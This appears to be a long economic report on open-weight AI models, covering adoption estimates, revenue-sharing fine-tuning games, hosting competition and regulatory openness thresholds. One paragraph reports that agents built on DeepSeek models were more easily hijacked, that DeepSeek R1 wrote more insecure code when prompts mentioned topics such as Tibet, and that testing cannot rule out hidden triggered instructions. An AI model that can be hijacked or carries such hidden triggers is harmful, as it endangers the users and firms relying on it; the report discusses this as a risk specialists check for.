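| Data | A detailed account of the datasets and how the developer sampled them | General categories (0.5) or no useful information (0) |
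| Architecture | A full technical report | Basic specifications (0.5) |
| Fine-tuning | Standard methods work on consumer or research hardware | Only lighter methods work, or instructions are limited (0.5) |
| Running the model | Mainstream software supports it | It needs proprietary software or extreme hardware (0.5) |

The adoption equation estimates how quality, openness and price affect the number of developers who choose a model, relative to the number who choose none of the models in the sample. Higher quality and greater openness both increase adoption, but their interaction is negative. The effect of openness is 6.453 − 14.923 × quality, so it falls as quality rises and reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43.

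The equation is in logarithms, so the table converts its predictions into percentages. They show the effect of gaining half a point on one dimension, which raises the overall index by 0.083. Meta would gain that half point if it replaced the Llama licence with Apache 2.0.

| Quality of the model | Effect of openness | Change in adoption from half a point on one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.71 | +61% |
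| 0.169 (median) | 3.93 | +39% |
| 0.30 | 1.98 | +18% |
| 0.432 | about 0 | none |
| 0.575 (highest) | −2.13 | −16% |

Jamison and Yu suggest that hardware explains the decline. Many firms can run and adapt a small model on their own machines, but the best open models need so much computing power that most users have to rent it, so freer terms are worth less to them. Jamison and Yu present this as an interpretation because they did not test it directly.

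A second equation estimates how users help to improve the next model. For every 100 additional developers who build on a model, its successor's quality is about 0.05 higher, nearly a third of the median quality. The successor also keeps about half of its predecessor's quality and gains from being larger. The paper lists several ways an owner can learn from users, including bug reports, public fine-tuning recipes, and datasets that record which answers people prefer.

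Jamison and Yu then estimated what each owner gains from openness. They found that immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate cost, and attributed the rest to the long-run value of better future models. Qwen was the only owner with a statistically significant short-run return, estimated at 0.62 units per adopter. The estimates were 0.38 for DeepSeek, 0.07 for Meta and 0.03 for Mistral.

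Leisten's theory would predict the Qwen result, because Alibaba has a large cloud business. But plausible values for DeepSeek range from −0.19 to 1.70, so the data cannot show whether its short-run return is zero or greater than Qwen's.

### How far to trust the estimates

Every model in the study already had open weights, so it measured how much more a developer opens a model, for instance by loosening its licence or describing its data. The results cannot show what would persuade a developer with an API to publish weights, which is the decision that matters most for regulation. Jamison and Yu also had no count of the firms that chose a closed model or no model. They assumed that these firms made up a third of the market, which makes the whole market 1.5 times the number of adopters they could see.

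The openness scores include points for fine-tuning and running a model, which depend partly on its hardware needs, so a large model scores lower than a small one published on identical terms. Since large models also tend to be better, some of the apparent decline in openness with quality comes from the index. The adoption equation has the same problem because it has no separate term for a model's size. A small model gets points for being easy to fine-tune, and the study measures adoption by counting the developers who build on it, many of whom chose it for that reason.

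Some scores also look wrong. The scoring guide lists Llama's licences as an example of what earns half a point, but Llama 3.2 3B gets a full point. DeepSeek's R1 gets half a point, although it has an MIT licence, which earns a full point under the guide. The points shown for Mistral Large average 0.33, but its index score is 0.42. These may be isolated errors among 95 models, but an error of half a point is as large as the licence change in the table above.

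The estimate of the cost of openness is the weakest part of the analysis. Nobody observes this cost directly, so Jamison and Yu assumed that each adopter was worth 2.5 units to the owner in the short run and calculated the cost that would explain the openness they saw. Keeping that cost fixed, they then estimated the short-run value of an adopter and got 0.03, about an eightieth of what they had assumed. They tried to repeat these steps until the two values agreed, but the calculation was unstable. When they started from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5, the parameter for the cost of openness changed from 0.0016 to 211.

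The sizes of these numbers mean little, by the study's own account. Its useful finding is that long-run value accounts for most of the benefit whichever starting value is used. But the method attributes to future quality whatever short-run returns can't explain, so a developer that publishes its weights to attract investors or please its government would look the same in these data as one that hopes to learn from its users.

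Recent events also raise doubts about the learning effect. Llama had a billion downloads by March 2025, according to PYMNTS' *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a large community of users was not enough to keep Meta near the front. Closed developers also learn from their users, with the advantage that every request passes through their own servers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead in one area by training directly on user feedback.

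### What developers have released

Some theories hold that developers lose more by releasing a model the better it is, and so predict that the strongest models will be the least open. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 models on their scores in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and on the share of each model's components that the developer kept closed. Higher-scoring models tended to be more closed, with a correlation of about 0.76. Pythia, T5 and Stable LM had no closed components and scored below 900, while Gemini had 92% of its components closed and scored 1,380.

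The comparison is weaker evidence about weights than it seems. Llama 3 has open weights but counts as 80% closed because Meta withheld most other components, while GPT-4, whose weights outsiders cannot download, counts as 82% closed. Llama 3 also scored slightly higher, at 1,269 against 1,256. Age matters too, since T5 dates from 2019 and would have scored poorly however it was released. In a separate list of benchmark results, Qiu and colleagues mislabel Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 as closed, although both have downloadable weights.

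RedMonk was tracking 96 models in September 2026 and classified 51% of them as open in some form. A small model for laptops and a company's flagship count equally in that figure, so following individual companies over time is more informative.

| Developer | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published GPT-2 in 2019 after a nine-month delay, then kept GPT-3 closed | Published gpt-oss in August 2025 and kept GPT-5 closed |
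| Meta | Published the weights of most Llama models | Launched Muse Spark closed in April 2026, published a version of it in October, and kept the newer Muse Wonder closed |
| Moonshot | Published Kimi K2 under a fairly loose licence | Published Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a stricter one |
| Alibaba | Kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed at first | Published a small version under Apache 2.0 and the large one under a restrictive licence |

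The clearest case is Meta, which published Llama models for years while they trailed the best closed ones, then stopped when it had a model that came close to them. That model, Muse Spark, was Meta's first without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. At the launch, Meta said it hoped to open later versions, according to an April article in Fortune (2026). In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model trained on Muse Spark's outputs.

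The open version of Muse Spark followed on 15 October, about six months after the original. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta might have given that explanation whatever its real motive, but releasing Muse Spark after it had a better model to keep is what one would expect if lost income mattered.

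OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in the same week as GPT-5, which it kept closed. An open model that is clearly weaker than the paid one takes fewer customers from it.

Companies can also delay publishing a model's weights. RedMonk found that Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1, and never published those of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. American developers now often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all, while Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days. During the delay, only the developer can sell access to the model, so it can collect API income while the model is new and publish the weights later. Habibi's firm faces the same choice in each period.

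### How far open models lag

Open models are usually some months behind the best models, which are closed. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, combined four benchmarks into one score, with the best model of each period set at 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

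Estimates of the lag since then vary with the test. Epoch AI put the average at three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train its model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles public questions. All these estimates leave out models that the closed laboratories have not yet released.

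### Whether Kimi K3 contradicts the theory

Kimi K3 complicates the claim that openness falls near the frontier. RedMonk describes K3 as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at roughly half the cost of Opus 4.8. K3 was behind the newest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked tenth on one set of practical tasks.

The case contradicts some versions of the claim more than others. Habibi's evidence concerns a model's lead over its rivals, and K3 had no lead. No developer has yet published the weights of a model that was clearly the best in the world when it came out. Tunguz, an investor, says open models drew level with closed ones on Chatbot Arena for almost a year after R1, then fell behind again in 2026. Moonshot also tightened its licence between K2 and K3, so if openness is a matter of degree, it became less open as its models improved, although it still published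 the weights.

Jamison and Yu's adoption equation is worse at explaining K3's release. It depends on a model's absolute quality, and every developer's models get better each year. K3 would almost certainly score above 0.43 on the scale they used, so the equation implies that greater openness would reduce its adoption. Their long-run benefit can't explain the release either, because it comes from learning from users, and openness would bring in fewer of them. In their model, the owner of such a good system therefore has no reason to be open.

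RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models grew from 4.5% of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers are probably more willing than most to switch models. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, which summarises earlier research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, found that closed models dominated the market, though not necessarily because they were better. Even so, the growth on OpenRouter is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness puts users off good models.

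A better explanation is that Moonshot has less to lose by publishing its weights. A Chinese startup would struggle to sell API access to Western companies that worry about sending their data to China, so the income it gives up is income it might never have earned. Investors pay for growth, and the Chinese government supports open models through vehicles such as an $8 billion national fund. This money lets a company publish a strong model that it could not afford to give away on commercial income alone, but it could also end. Newcomer, a startup newsletter, reported in June 2026 that some Western laboratories had already moved away from open models because of doubts about the business model and worries about security.

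## What it costs and earns to specialise an open model

A hospital, a bank or a maker of programming tools usually has to adapt a general-purpose open-weight model to its own work, test the result and pay to run it. It will do so only if it expects to earn the money back, which depends partly on how much of the revenue the model's developer takes.

### The fine-tuning game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe this relationship as a game between a developer and a specialist. The two firms make three decisions in order:

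1. They agree on the revenue share δ, a number between 0 and 1, that the developer will receive.
2. The developer pays to build a general-purpose model with baseline performance α0.
3. The specialist pays to raise performance in its own field from α0 to α1, and the firms divide the revenue.

Each firm knows the other's costs. If they can't agree on δ, neither earns anything.

In the simplest case, revenue equals α1, the developer's cost is α0² and the specialist's cost is (α1 − α0)². Because the costs are squares, each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

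The solution starts from the last decision, which the specialist makes after α0 is fixed. Raising performance by *x* earns the specialist an extra (1 − δ)*x* and costs it *x*², so its profit is highest when *x* = (1 − δ)/2. The developer can work this out in advance, and because nothing it does to the base model changes *x*, it chooses α0 to maximise δα0 − α0², which gives α0 = δ/2. The table shows the results, which can be read as millions of dollars.

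| Developer's share δ | Developer builds | Specialist adds | Final performance | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One firm owns both stages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | – | – | 0.5 |

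Final performance is 0.5 at every split, because the two firms have the same costs and a change in δ only moves effort from one to the other. Joint profit is highest when they share the work evenly, since two improvements of 0.25 cost 0.125 in total and a single improvement of 0.5 costs twice as much. With an equal split, the firms together earn 3/8, while a single firm that owned both stages would earn 1/2 and produce a model with twice the performance.

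### Why both firms invest too little

Each firm pays the full cost of its own improvements but receives only part of the revenue they bring in. At an equal split, the specialist stops improving the model when another dollar of revenue would cost it 50 cents, since it keeps only 50 cents of that dollar. A single owner would keep going until another dollar of revenue cost a dollar. Changing the split δ can't solve this, because raising one firm's share lowers the other's.

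A developer with all the bargaining power may still choose to share revenue with the specialist. Suppose the specialist can make a given improvement at half the developer's cost. If the developer took all the revenue, the specialist would do nothing and the developer would earn 0.25. If the developer took two-thirds, it would earn 0.33, because the specialist's work would add more than the developer gave up. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets outside companies write iPhone apps and splits the revenue with them.

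When neither firm can dictate the terms, the revenue split depends on the bargaining rule. A rule that maximises total profit gives almost all the revenue to the firm with much lower costs. If the rule instead maximises the smaller of the two profits, the specialist still gets about a third of the revenue when its costs are enormous, because the model earns nothing if the specialist refuses the deal.

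Most general-purpose models serve many specialists, and Laufer and colleagues extend the game to cover them. If ten identical specialists each give the developer 10% of their revenue, each specialist adds 0.45, close to the 0.5 that a single owner would add in each field. The developer builds a base of 0.5, which falls much further short of the 5 that a single owner would build. Any improvement to the base raises revenue in all ten fields, but the developer collects only a tenth of each field's gain.

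Free weights correspond to a δ of zero. The specialist then invests the full 0.5, but the developer has no reason to build anything. Real developers publish models, so they must have income that the game leaves out, such as the cloud services and investors' money described earlier. When developers have that income, free weights strongly encourage specialists to invest. The game also leaves out the cost of running the model, which open release passes to the specialist. Nobody has published the revenue splits between actual developers and specialists needed to test the game.

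### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

Laufer and colleagues divide specialists into contributors, which invest in improving a model; free-riders, which sell it without improving it; and abstainers, which decide it isn't worth using. They show that a specialist's group usually depends on whether its share of the revenue from the unimproved model covers its fixed costs, and whether a small improvement would raise its share by more than the improvement costs.

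Suppose an unimproved model would bring in $10 million in some field and the specialist would keep half. The specialist can then afford fixed costs of up to $5 million, and a small improvement is worthwhile if it costs less than 50 cents for each extra dollar of revenue it brings in.

| Fixed costs | Cost of the first extra dollar of revenue | What the specialist does |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 30 cents | Contributes |
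| $2 million | 70 cents | Free-rides |
| $6 million | 70 cents | Abstains |
| $6 million | 30 cents | Contributes if it can add enough revenue, and otherwise abstains |

In the last row, the specialist starts with a $1 million loss and gains 20 cents on every extra dollar of revenue. If the cost of improvement stayed the same, it would need more than $5 million of extra revenue to make a profit.

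A lower δ makes both conditions easier to meet. With free weights, the same specialist could afford fixed costs of up to $10 million and would pursue any improvement that earned more than it cost. But it would also have to pay for hosting, which adds to its fixed costs and could lead it to abstain instead of contributing.

The result assumes that profit has a single peak as the specialist invests more. That may not hold in fields where a model is nearly worthless until it is very reliable. A tool that gets 80% of legal citations right might sell badly while one that gets 99% right sells very well, so a small improvement would look unprofitable even though a large one would be profitable.

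### What a specialist pays for

Training is only one part of a specialist's budget, and perhaps not the hardest part. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the research firm SlashData surveyed more than 1,400 developers for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and asked what obstacles they faced. The most common was high infrastructure or compute costs (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment (23%). Only 18% named the difficulty of fine-tuning. The survey counted how often developers mentioned a problem, not how much they spent on it.

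A specialist's own data is often its main advantage over the developer. For Composer 2's reinforcement learning, Cursor designed coding tasks to resemble its users' sessions. It has not disclosed what additional data it used for the next version, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Most of the compute in the first stage of Composer 2's training went on passages of up to 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase used passages of up to 256,000 tokens so the model could handle long files, and a brief final phase used selected coding tasks. Few firms that specialise a model need training on this scale. Many train only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged.

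Cursor found that public benchmarks were a poor guide to the work its customers do. In two widely used sets of coding tasks, the typical solution changes 7 to 10 lines of code, and the task description is 1,185 to 3,055 characters long. In Cursor's own benchmark, the median solution changes 181 lines and the median description has 390 characters, so the model has to work out much of what the user wants. Cursor also has to keep rewriting the benchmark as users give the model larger jobs.

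A specialist also has to check for faults in the base model. The Manhattan Institute cites a US government evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even if that subject was irrelevant to the task. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness itself was not the cause. Testing can find problems like these, but it can't rule out a hidden instruction that activates only in rare circumstances.

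Hosting costs last as long as the product does and depend heavily on the model's size. According to Mozilla's figures for September 2026, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) scored 23 points below. Cursor trained extra layers for Composer 2 solely to make it run faster. These layers guess several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses.

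The payments company Stripe cut its running costs by 73% by serving open models with the free program vLLM, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese summary of the July edition of Mozilla's report. Stripe now handles 50 million requests a day on a third of the GPUs. If it was already running models on its own GPUs, as that comparison suggests, much of the saving may have come from better software rather than from leaving a closed provider.

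A better base model can make earlier training obsolete. Suppose a specialist spends $1.2 million on data and tests that it can reuse with any base model, and $800,000 on training that it must repeat for each new one. The adapted model earns $300,000 a month more than an unadapted one would, and a better base model arrives every four months. Each round then brings in an extra $1.2 million, which covers the training and leaves $400,000 towards the data and tests. The specialist breaks even after three rounds, or one year. If it also had to redo the data and tests each time, it would lose $800,000 in every round.

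A specialist could realistically have to start again after four months, as the gap between Composer 2 and Kimi K3 showed. Mozilla estimates that open models match the abilities of closed ones after a little over four months. A specialist that expects to start again so soon will spend more of its money on data and tests, and less on training that works with only one model.

### Competition among hosting firms

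The Manhattan Institute lists Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses among the hosts of open models, along with specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks. They all sell the same models, so they compete mainly on price and speed. If the computing costs 50 cents per million tokens and one host charges $2, another can take its customers by charging $1.80 and still make a good profit. Further undercutting brings the price close to 50 cents.

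Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier. Better chips and smaller models account for part of the fall, and open models seem to have contributed too. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes how Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek cut prices sharply within a few months in 2024 and forced the wider market to respond.

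On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output price by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Customers can move to another host if a model's weights are public, so its developer has less power over prices than the owner of a closed model.

A restrictive licence, like Meta's for Muse Spark Open, can restore some of that power. Firms that want to offer Kimi K3 to others, or to sell fine-tuning of it, must sign a commercial agreement with Moonshot, according to Assodigitale's *Laguna S2.1, Inkling e Kimi K3 rilanciano i modelli open*. If Moonshot charges hosts a fee, they will probably pass it on, and the specialist would then give Moonshot a share of its revenue, much as in the fine-tuning game.

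Competition between hosts also gives a specialist less reason to buy its own hardware. Suppose a server and the staff to run it cost $30,000 a month. If a closed model costs $5 per million tokens, the server is cheaper for a firm that uses more than 6 billion tokens a month. If competing hosts offer an open model at $1 per million tokens, the server is cheaper only above 30 billion tokens a month, assuming it can handle that many.

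### Open weights, a fine-tuning service or a stronger closed model

A firm that specialises models doesn't have to use open weights. It can fine-tune some closed models through the developer's API, or write careful instructions for the strongest closed model and do no training.

| | Adapting open weights | Fine-tuning a closed model through an API | Prompting a stronger closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
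| Cost before launch | Data, training and tests | Data, tests and the developer's training fee | Writing and testing instructions |
| Cost of running it | The firm's own hardware, or the price set by competing hosts | The developer's price | The developer's price |
| Control | The firm can change anything and keep a version indefinitely | Only the kinds of training the developer offers | Instructions and connected tools only |
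| Private data | Can stay on the firm's machines | Training examples and requests go to the developer | Requests go to the developer |
| If the supplier withdraws | The existing copy still works | The firm loses the adapted model | The firm moves its instructions to another model and tests again |

Some companies sell services for fine-tuning open models. Thinking Machines, an American startup, sells one called Tinker, which earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Assodigitale. The company has published the weights of its own large model, Inkling, mainly as a base for Tinker's customers. It gives away the model and charges for adapting it, as the theory of complements would predict.

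The bill for a closed model grows with use. @IT reports that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, then limited spending to $1,500 a month per employee for each tool. A firm that runs an open model on its own hardware can predict its costs better, but it pays for the hardware even when few people use the model.

**Quality.** Closed models still lead on some kinds of work. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of Kimi K3 on a test of professional tasks scored with Elo, a rating system from chess. By the usual formula, that means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Mozilla also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41% on a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens. A law firm that needs to search very long files would struggle to close that gap by fine-tuning.

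**Privacy.** A firm that keeps sensitive material on its own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, becomes responsible for security, updates and legal compliance. Closed providers often sell their models with independent security audits, terms for American health data and a promise not to keep customers' requests. A small clinic might find it easier to comply by using a closed service, even though it would have to send its data to the provider.

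Two events in 2026 showed how quickly a firm that depends on a closed model can lose access to it. On 12 June an American export order required Anthropic to stop providing Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and businesses that relied on the model had no warning. Then, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It temporarily extended the access that day, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

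A firm could have kept using an open model it had already downloaded through both events, but it still depends on someone to publish the next one. The Manhattan Institute argues that builders choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, which makes them hard to plan around. Chinese models carry political risks of their own. Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026) describes a November report by two US House committees, which questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor about their use of Chinese models. The committees want to bar such models from federal computer systems and contract work, but they concede that no American open-weight model matches their combination of price and quality.

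Some teams specialise open models for reasons other than money. Researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross to tune an open medical model to its humanitarian guidelines, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). They are still preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania, so there is no evidence yet of how well the model works with patients. A commercial developer would have little reason to do this work. In the fine-tuning game, the team is a contributor whose return isn't revenue.

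### Who gets a product into use

Open models are popular with developers, but teams that use them are less likely to put a product into service. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Of the teams using open models, 51% had put a product into service, compared with 63% of those using closed models. The gap was small at small companies, where the rates were 53% for open models and 54% for closed ones. At large companies it was much wider, at 57% and 73%.

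Mozilla concludes that the problem is tools and trust rather than money, since large companies have money. That is plausible, but its own data suggest that the models are also part of the problem. In the July edition, complaints about poor performance showed the largest gap between developers who had given up on open models and those who still used them, at 12 percentage points. The gap was 11 points for integration with existing systems and 10 for maintenance. The survey can't show whether similar teams would have done better with a closed model, since firms with difficult requirements, such as keeping all data in house, may be more likely to choose an open one.

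### Measured gains and how long they last

Cursor has published the most detailed evidence on what specialisation adds. Its researchers gave three copies of a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, different amounts of extra training on code, then put each through the same short round of fine-tuning and the same run of reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also scored higher in reinforcement learning. Extra training on code therefore seems to make reinforcement learning more productive, although the experiment tested only three amounts of extra training and measured results on Cursor's own training tasks.

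Cursor's Composer 2, from March 2026, and Composer 2.5, from May, both started from Kimi K2.5, so the difference between them comes mostly from Cursor's further work. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests software repair in several programming languages, and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line window. Handy AI's *Model Drop* gives Composer 2.5's scores as 79.8 and 69.3. Two months of further specialisation therefore raised the scores by about 6 to 8 points, if Cursor ran the tests in the same way both times.

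| Test | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 63.2% | 61.6% by default, 64.8% at its highest setting | 59.2% |

The specialised model did best, relative to the others, on the test most like its training. It beat GPT-5.5 by 4 points on Cursor's own benchmark but trailed it by 13 on Terminal-Bench. Cursor reasonably argues that many Terminal-Bench tasks, such as calculating chess moves, are unlike ordinary programming, but it also designed the benchmark on which its model looks strongest.

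Newer general models soon overtook Composer 2.5. About two months after its release, Kimi K3, from Moonshot, which also developed Composer's base model, scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about 19 points higher. The difference is approximate because the test version had changed and Moonshot may have run it differently, but it is more than twice what Cursor gained on Terminal-Bench between its two versions of Composer. Cursor could have gained more on that test by switching to a better base than by training the old one further, and a specialist with less money would have even more reason to wait for a better base.

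Composer 2.5 could still be worth using after it fell behind. Artificial Analysis ranked it third among coding agents overall and second on both cost and time per task. The standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A specialised model doesn't have to beat every general model if it does a common job well enough and cheaply. Cursor doesn't report what Composer cost to develop or how much revenue it added, so it isn't publicly known whether the model has made money.

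### What counts of derivatives and downloads leave out

Hugging Face's *State of Open Models* report of August 2026 is the most widely quoted evidence on how many firms and individuals adapt open models. In a passage quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. It counted 82,506 derived from Google's models and about 58,000 from Meta's.

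Many of these derivatives are not specialised models. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* says that derivatives can include combinations of existing models and compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, as well as versions trained on new data. The third-largest source in Hugging Face's count is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed copies and files ready for fine-tuning. According to Fortune, Alibaba says Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure.

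To make its count of derivatives more meaningful, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes copies repackaged for home computers and any derivative with five downloads or fewer. Qwen still has the large lead in new derivatives described earlier. The filter is imperfect, since Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam. This kind of filter also cannot show how much anyone spent on a derivative or whether a business uses it.

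Download counts have different problems. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model to its own servers and runs it for millions of customers may add only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters received about three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot.

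The totals also depend on who is counting. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, or nearly 300 million a month, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads for February, partly because they left out models that do not generate text. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous paper under review, found 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over the five years to August 2025. Growth explains some of the difference, but people are unlikely to have chosen Qwen almost as often in seven months as they had chosen all those models in five years.

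A model family can also lose commercial use while people continue to build derivatives of it. Llama still had about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, but its share of open-model traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. DeepSeek had the largest share of that traffic at 31.1%, followed by Xiaomi at 27.2%. These figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so Llama may have kept a little traffic.

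Cursor offered Composer 2 only inside its own product, as VentureBeat noted at the launch, and did not publish the weights, so one of the largest known adaptations of an open model adds nothing to Kimi's count of derivatives. Jamison and Yu's estimates rely on Hugging Face, so they also leave out specialists that keep their work private. Those firms probably invest the most, because a company that has spent millions adapting a model has good reason not to give the result away.

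## How an openness threshold backed by a penalty changes the release decision

Specialists invest most when they can modify a model freely and keep most of the revenue, but the developer decides whether they can. A regulator can try to influence that decision by setting an openness threshold θ and imposing a penalty *p* on any developer that falls short. Qiu and colleagues extended the fine-tuning game to work out when this succeeds. In their version, the same kind of rule can lead one developer to open its model, another to keep its model closed and accept the penalty, and a third to take its model off the market.

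### The order of moves

The regulator announces θ and *p* before the game begins. The two firms then act in this order:

1. The developer and the specialist bargain over δ, the developer's share of revenue.
2. The developer, which has already built a model with baseline performance α0, chooses its openness ω.
3. The specialist decides whether to adopt the model and how far to improve it, from α0 to α1.

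Revenue equals α1, as in the basic game. The developer now chooses only how openly to release the base model, ω, and no longer how good a model to build. If ω is exactly 0, the developer doesn't release the model at all. A closed commercial model has an ω slightly above 0.

### What each firm earns

The two profits are:

- Developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α1 − α0ω − c(1 − ω)α1 − p, where the developer pays *p* only if ω is below θ
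- Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α1 − (α1 − α0)²/ω − cωα1

The new symbol, ε, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures what the developer gains in reputation from an open release.

| Term | What it stands for | What happens as openness rises |
|---|---|---|
| δ(1 − ω)α1 | The developer's revenue from licences and usage fees | Falls, and the specialist keeps the difference |
| εωα1 | The developer's gain in reputation | Rises |
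| α0ω | The developer's cost of documenting the model and managing the risks of release | Rises, and costs more for a stronger model |
| cα1 | The cost of running the model | Moves from the developer to the specialist, with no change in the total |
| (α1 − α0)²/ω | The specialist's cost of improving the model | Falls |
| p | The penalty | Stays the same below θ and disappears at θ |

Suppose δ is 0.5. At an openness of 0.3, the developer collects 35% of revenue instead of 50%, and pays 70% of the cost of running the model. An improvement of 0.1 costs the specialist 0.01 if the model is fully open, 0.033 at an openness of 0.3, and 1 at an openness of 0.01. That last cost is far more than the improvement could earn.

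### How much the specialist adds

As in the basic game, the solution starts from the specialist's decision. Each extra unit of performance earns the specialist 1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω, after the developer's share and the cost of hosting. The next unit costs it 2(α1 − α0)/ω. The specialist stops when the two are equal, which gives

α1 = α0 + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

In this formula, greater openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist and raises the share of revenue the specialist keeps. With δ at 0.5 and *c* at 0.01, the specialist adds 0.027 at an openness of 0.1, 0.097 at 0.3, 0.238 at 0.6 and 0.495 at 1.

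The improvement doesn't depend on α0 and can't exceed 0.5. A specialist could therefore multiply the performance of a model with an α0 of 0.1, but could raise that of a model with an α0 of 1 by at most half. In this game, "weak" and "strong" describe a model's quality relative to what adaptation can add. The same model might be strong at office work and weak at medical notes in a minority language. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to choose between a general measure of performance and a separate one for each field.

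### The developer's options

The developer can predict the specialist's response, so it can calculate its profit at every level of openness. Because the penalty is a lump sum, the developer never stops slightly short of the threshold θ. It stays closed, opens exactly to θ, opens fully, or chooses an intermediate level where its profit peaks.

Let *k* = δ − c, the share of revenue that a closed developer keeps after paying for hosting. An intermediate peak has to satisfy

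(3/2)k(ε − k)ω² + [(ε − k)(1 − δ) + k²]ω + k(1 − δ)/2 − (1 + k − ε)α0 = 0

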